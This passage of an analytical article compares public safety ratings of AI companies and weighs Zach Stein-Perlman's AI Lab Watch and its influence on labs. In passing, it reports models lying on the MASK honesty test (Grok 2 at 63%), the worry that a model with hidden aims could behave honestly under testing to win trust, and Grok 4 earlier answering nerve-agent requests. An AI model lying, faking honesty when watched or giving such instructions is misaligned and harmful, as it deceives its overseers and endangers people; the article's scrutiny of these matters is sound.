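A case involving Google is less clear. In February 2026 Google released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When asked about them, a spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older model applied, and then that Google had done additional ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspected from the timing that users had already been using an unannounced model. Google may have done the tests without publishing them.

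The Watchtower also covers changes that don't break any rules, such as Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment from the February 2026 version of its policy. A rater who only checked whether Anthropic followed its current policy would miss that change.

These records show more about a company's conduct than a percentage does, but they are harder to compare. The Midas Project has more chances to find a violation when a company's promises are detailed than when they are vague or absent, so counting entries would be a poor way to rank companies.

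### The four efforts compared

| | AI Lab Watch | SaferAI | Future of Life Institute | Midas Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Zach Stein-Perlman | SaferAI researchers | Seven outside experts selected by the institute | Midas Project staff |
| What evidence counts | Public information of many kinds | Safety frameworks | Public documents, news reports, outside benchmarks and a company survey | Published policies, model reports and company statements |
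| Documents or conduct | Both, where conduct is public | Documents | Both | Seoul Tracker: mainly documents. Watchtower: policy changes and conduct |
| How weights are set | One person's judgment of importance and available signal | Equal for the four dimensions; researchers' judgment within them | Reviewers' judgment within domains; equal for the six domains | Seoul Tracker: graders' judgment. Watchtower: no scores to weight |
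| Whether companies are consulted | No survey | No survey | Survey; five of nine answered in 2026 | Asks for comment in some cases |
| How often it is updated | Not since September 2025 | Irregularly; last in July 2026 | About twice a year | As companies publish or change policies |

### Why Google DeepMind's rank varies

Google DeepMind came second in AI Lab Watch, third in the Future of Life Institute's index and fifth in SaferAI's ratings. In July 2025, AI Lab Watch scored DeepMind at 21% and Meta at 5%, but SaferAI put Meta ahead, with 21% to DeepMind's 20%.

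In AI Lab Watch, DeepMind earned 7.8 points from risk assessment and another 7.8 from safety research, together about three quarters of its total. Much of the evidence for those categories is in system cards and research papers, and SaferAI counts neither.

DeepMind looks much weaker when judged on its framework alone. Stelling and colleagues found that DeepMind's framework relied heavily on optional wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Meta's framework set out specific scenarios in which its models could contribute to a catastrophe. Meta led by 1 point on identification, 6 on analysis and 4 on governance, while DeepMind led by 7 on treatment. If the four categories are weighted equally, Meta leads by (1 + 6 + 4 − 7) ÷ 4 = 1 point overall.

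The Future of Life Institute's grades support this explanation. In July 2026, DeepMind was ahead of Meta in all six domains, but the gap was smallest in safety frameworks, where DeepMind got a C and Meta a C-. That domain uses SaferAI's indicators. In information sharing, DeepMind got a B- and Meta a D+. DeepMind publishes much more than Meta about its models and research, but its formal commitments are about as weak as Meta's.

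Whether DeepMind or OpenAI ranks higher also depends on which subjects a rating covers. AI Lab Watch's 2025 scorecard gave little weight to information sharing and none to governance. In the institute's index, the two together make up a third of the total. In the December 2025 edition, OpenAI scored higher than DeepMind in both and finished second overall.

### Whether agreement on the leaders is independent confirmation

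Anthropic came first in AI Lab Watch, in SaferAI's ratings and in the Future of Life Institute's index. The edition of the index published in the same month as AI Lab Watch's July 2025 scores, *AI Safety Index* (2025), gave Anthropic 2.64, OpenAI 2.10 and Google DeepMind 1.76. Anthropic's lead is unlikely to be just a result of Stein-Perlman's personal taste, because different people reached the same conclusion using different criteria and weights.

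The three ratings' agreement about Anthropic is good evidence that the company has disclosed and promised more than its competitors, but weaker evidence that it runs less risk. All three depend mostly on what companies choose to publish, so a company that gained in AI Lab Watch by describing its precautions well can gain in the others too. The ratings are also not independent of one another, since the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence and AI Lab Watch's list of safety research.

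The institute's current harms domain depends less on companies' own accounts because it includes benchmarks from outside groups such as Stanford University and the Center for AI Safety. Anthropic also led this domain in July 2026 with a B-, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta ranked fourth overall but got a D- in this domain, below Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, which each got a C-.

Ratings that test models directly can provide a more independent check. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced one such index in December 2026. It combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether models keep refusing harmful requests when users try common tricks to get around their safeguards. It also measures whether models still answer harmless requests, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. A company can't improve its result by writing a better policy document.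 However, the index covers only how models respond to requests, not security, internal use of models or whether a company would delay a dangerous release.

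## How company staff responded and whether the site had influence

Stein-Perlman and the organisations behind the other ratings could change a company only by persuading its staff or helping outsiders put pressure on it. A reply from staff shows that criticism reached the company and how somebody there reasoned about it. When a company does what a critic wanted, its reasons are usually unclear. Citations show that other people found the site's work useful, so it could have affected companies through them.

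### Anthropic and the list of requests

The fullest reply from company staff was to a list of requests rather than to the scorecard. *Asks for Anthropic* (2024) lists about twenty things Stein-Perlman wanted the company to do. He thought Anthropic was the best frontier lab on safety, and chose it because it was the most likely to listen to him. He wrote that a list for any other lab would include most of the same requests and many more.

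He wanted Anthropic to let outside auditors test its models before release and publish what they found. He also wanted it to publish redacted security reports, stop opposing good regulation, and encourage staff to talk publicly about their views on AI risk. Some of these requests, especially those on outside testing and security, overlap with the scorecard's criteria, so the reply is somewhat relevant to the criteria too.

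Stein-Perlman had sent most of the list to Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic two weeks before posting it. Hatfield-Dodds showed it to some colleagues, then replied in the thread that many of the requests were "unimplementable for various reasons". He said that AI safety did not yet have any auditors or audit standards, and that if dozens of organisations asked to audit its models, Anthropic would need a way to choose between them. It would also have to settle who could say what about the results, and whether the auditors could be trusted with versions of a model that the public can't use, since leaked access had already led to serious abuse.

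More generally, he wrote that when people asked Anthropic to do more of something, the company had usually thought about the idea already and concluded that the current amount was the best available tradeoff. He would have been happy to see Anthropic share more on some subjects, but this would take time from people who were already overloaded.

That is a reasonable objection to any checklist, because a criterion gives credit for a practice without counting its drawbacks. But outsiders can't check whether Anthropic had found the best tradeoff when the company keeps its reasoning internal. The obstacles to auditing have also shrunk since 2024. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits, although its reviewers still found no independent audit of the company's safety evaluations.

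Hatfield-Dodds said he felt free to discuss his views in public but found it "absolutely exhausting" to do so without revealing anything confidential. He often ran comments past several colleagues and redrafted them before posting. He asked readers to imagine a long conversation about AI risk in which they could not reveal anything they had learned from LessWrong. He also blamed a "loud minority" for making the community around AI safety the most hostile environment he spent time in.

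Several readers sympathised but thought Anthropic owed the public more. A commenter called aysja argued that labs "owe humanity" a much clearer picture of how they would handle a dangerous model, because Anthropic's policy left the response largely to its own discretion. People had repeatedly told aysja that the company's conduct would look better to someone who knew what was happening inside it, a claim no outsider could verify. Ben Pace mostly blamed Anthropic's leaders, who he thought had made the confidentiality rules far too strict. An Anthropic employee replied that the people who set the rules saw the difficulty of communicating publicly as a drawback, not a benefit.

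Stein-Perlman defended Anthropic against some of the critics. He argued that it was a mistake to judge a lab without considering who would build powerful AI in its place. One commenter replied that being better than OpenAI was far too low a standard for a company building something that might kill everyone. The two sides disagreed about whether a relative rating is useful when every company might be unacceptably dangerous.

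Two and a half days after posting the list, Stein-Perlman added a note at the top saying that he still thought the list was fine, but that sharing it had been "a poor use of everyone's attention". He wrote in the thread that the replies tended to make him sad and distracted, and that he would prefer people to stop commenting.

The exchange is good evidence that people at Anthropic took his requests seriously enough to answer them, but nothing in it suggests that he changed their minds.

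### xAI's silence

xAI published its first full safety framework in August 2025. In AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), Stein-Perlman criticised the limit on lying in the MASK honesty test, which Grok Code Fast 1 later exceeded. MASK gives a model a reason to lie. In one example, the model has to promote a zoo, and a potential visitor asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

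Stein-Perlman objected that a model with secret aims could behave honestly on such a test to gain people's trust. He also thought the 50% limit was far too high, because the remaining answers include evasions and refusals as well as honest ones. Grok 2, an earlier xAI model, had lied 63% of the time and answered honestly only 14%.

Stein-Perlman was also unconvinced by xAI's claim that it could prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing its critical model information. He pointed out that the company had given no justification, and suggested that an auditor could check the claim and comment publicly without revealing sensitive details.

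When he republished the post in the site's newsletter a week later, he noted that xAI had not replied and that he had heard no disagreements. A week without a reply is weak evidence, since xAI may have ignored the criticism or nobody responsible for the framework may have seen it.

### Changes that followed criticism

One item on the Anthropic list is labeled "Done!" Stein-Perlman had asked the company to set up a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding flaws in its models, or at least to talk about its plans for one. Anthropic had reasons to do this whether or not he asked. As he wrote in the request, it had committed to such a program more than a year earlier and was the only frontier lab without one.

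The length of the list also matters, because anyone who makes many sensible requests should expect some to be met by coincidence. If, for illustration, each of twenty requests had an independent 5% chance of being something Anthropic was about to do anyway, the probability that at least one would be met without any influence from Stein-Perlman would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

In a similar case, OpenAI had promised in its safety framework to keep a public scorecard of its models' risk levels in each category. When it released GPT-4o in 2024, it said only that the model did not exceed medium risk in any category. Stein-Perlman complained about this repeatedly in *Zach Stein-Perlman's Shortform*. OpenAI later added a short risk scorecard to its GPT-4o page. Five days after he posted about the addition, OpenAI published a full report with most of what he had wanted.

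Here too, OpenAI was carrying out its own promise. Journalists had reported that it rushed the model's safety tests, and senators had questioned it about safety that summer. It had probably started preparing the report before his last post. His complaints may have added to the pressure, but there is no way to separate their effect from these other causes.

The case for influence is stronger when a company reverses a practice soon after somebody exposes it. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in 2024 that OpenAI had threatened departing employees with the loss of their equity unless they signed non-disparagement agreements. OpenAI, which had not been publicly planning a change for a year, then said it was contacting former employees to release them from those obligations. There is no comparable evidence of influence for either change that Stein-Perlman had asked for.

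xAI also changed after he criticised it, but the timing favours other explanations. He noticed that Grok 4 had stopped complying with a direct request for instructions to make a nerve agent, which it had still answered a week earlier. He reported this in the same post as his criticism, so the post probably came too late to be the cause. xAI had also announced new safeguards when it published the framework.

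xAI issued a new framework dated 30 December 2025, which it said complied with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) (xAI, 2025). The law came into force in January 2026, and that deadline, only days away, explains the framework's date better than a blog post from four months earlier.

SaferAI's ratings raise the same problem on a larger scale. TIME reported that between October 2024 and July 2025, xAI's score rose from 0% to 18% and Meta's from 14% to 22%. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, told Semafor that companies initially "weren't even writing down their plans". But their promises at the Seoul summit gave them a reason to write plans even without SaferAI's scores. SaferAI had also made its method more detailed between the two rounds, which accounted for some of the changes in scores.

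Anthropic's score fell over the same period, partly because, days before releasing its Claude 4 models, it had removed commitments on insider threats from its policy. Campos called this "very bad process". SaferAI had already rated the company once by then, but the prospect of a lower score evidently did not stop it from making the change.

### How companies reacted to other ratings

Companies have mostly responded to the larger ratings through spokespeople, and only when journalists asked. Google DeepMind gave the most specific reply, telling TIME in July 2025 that the SaferAI and Future of Life Institute reports did not take into account all of its safety efforts. This fairly describes SaferAI's method, but it is less convincing as a reply to the institute, which considers much more evidence.

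The replies to the institute's December 2025 index were vaguer. According to *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (Kachwala, 2025), Google DeepMind promised to keep innovating on safety as its models improved. OpenAI said it shared its frameworks and research to help advance industry standards, while xAI replied "Legacy media lies" in what seemed to be an automated message. Anthropic, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not respond. Mistral objected that the July 2026 index does not suit its approach, according to AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026).

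None of these companies said that a rating had changed what it did. The most direct claim of influence comes from Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, who told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies. He said more than half of them had taken part after showing little or no interest at first.

Tegmark may know about conversations that outsiders don't, but he also has an interest in believing that the survey works. Participation has not kept growing. Cumming reported that five of eight companies took part in December 2025 and five of nine in July 2026. Answering a survey is also far easier for a company than changing its safety practices.

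### Who used the site's work

The best evidence that AI Lab Watch had a lasting effect is the Future of Life Institute's index. The institute named the site and its companion, AI Safety Claims Analysis, among the projects that inspired the index. It also based one of the index's 37 indicators on a dataset that Stein-Perlman had compiled to score companies on boosting safety research.

The dataset lists research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or from AI systems pursuing the wrong aims. It includes work on scalable oversight and on how models work internally, but leaves out research on making models more capable. Stein-Perlman's entries run to July 2025. The institute added publications up to the end of May 2026 and extended the search to five more companies. It counted 46 publications from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, 9 from Meta, 4 from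 Alibaba Cloud and none from the other four companies.

The index has six domains, and this indicator is one of four in its domain, so with equal weights it would make up about 4% of a company's overall score. Hendrycks's objection about what counts as alignment research also applies to the institute's indicator, since Meta's total of nine still depends on that kind of judgment.

The press used the site's monitoring of company documents. The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025) credited AI Lab Watch with pointing out that xAI had violated its own policy by releasing Grok Code Fast 1, and noted that nobody had reported the violation before. Gallagher later described the same case for the Midas Project. The article appeared the week California's governor signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI companies to follow their own safety policies. Under such a law,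 a violation that a watchdog finds by comparing two documents could become a legal problem for the company.

The Midas Project's own work had also reached the press when there was a specific broken promise to report. 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* (2025) quoted a TechCrunch article that credited the group with noticing xAI's missed deadline.

Scott Alexander's widely read blog Astral Codex Ten also cited the site. An online index of the blog lists two posts under *AI Lab Watch*, from March and December 2025. One cited Stein-Perlman's argument that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect company directors, might be powerless in practice.

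### What Stein-Perlman was trying to do

AI Lab Watch attracted little public attention, but Stein-Perlman had given up on seeking it before he launched the site. Readers of the launch post on the EA Forum tried to change his mind. One suggested a simplified version that people could share easily, like the election scorecards of an Australian animal welfare group. Another argued that more attention would greatly increase the site's impact and was probably achievable with an institution behind it. Stein-Perlman answered that even a thousand times as much public attention would still be only a little. He expected a better-placed project to come along and thought it was probably better to wait for that.

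He was largely right about this. SaferAI published its first ratings that October. The Future of Life Institute's index closely matches the version he had described, and TIME, Reuters, AFP and Axios have each covered at least one edition.

He distinguished between holding labs accountable and helping them improve, and his success at helping is harder to assess because that work happens partly in private. For example, he originally meant the Anthropic list mainly as help, and he sent it to Hatfield-Dodds before posting it. Some of his influence could therefore be missing from the public record, although that possibility is not evidence that he had any.

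Stein-Perlman has since moved into philanthropy. He describes his work on his EA Forum profile as researching donation opportunities, and on another forum profile as prioritization research for longtermist philanthropy, which means working out which donations would do the most for the long-term future. His EA Forum posts in late 2025 covered the tax treatment of donations and how giving to political campaigns can hurt a donor's career.
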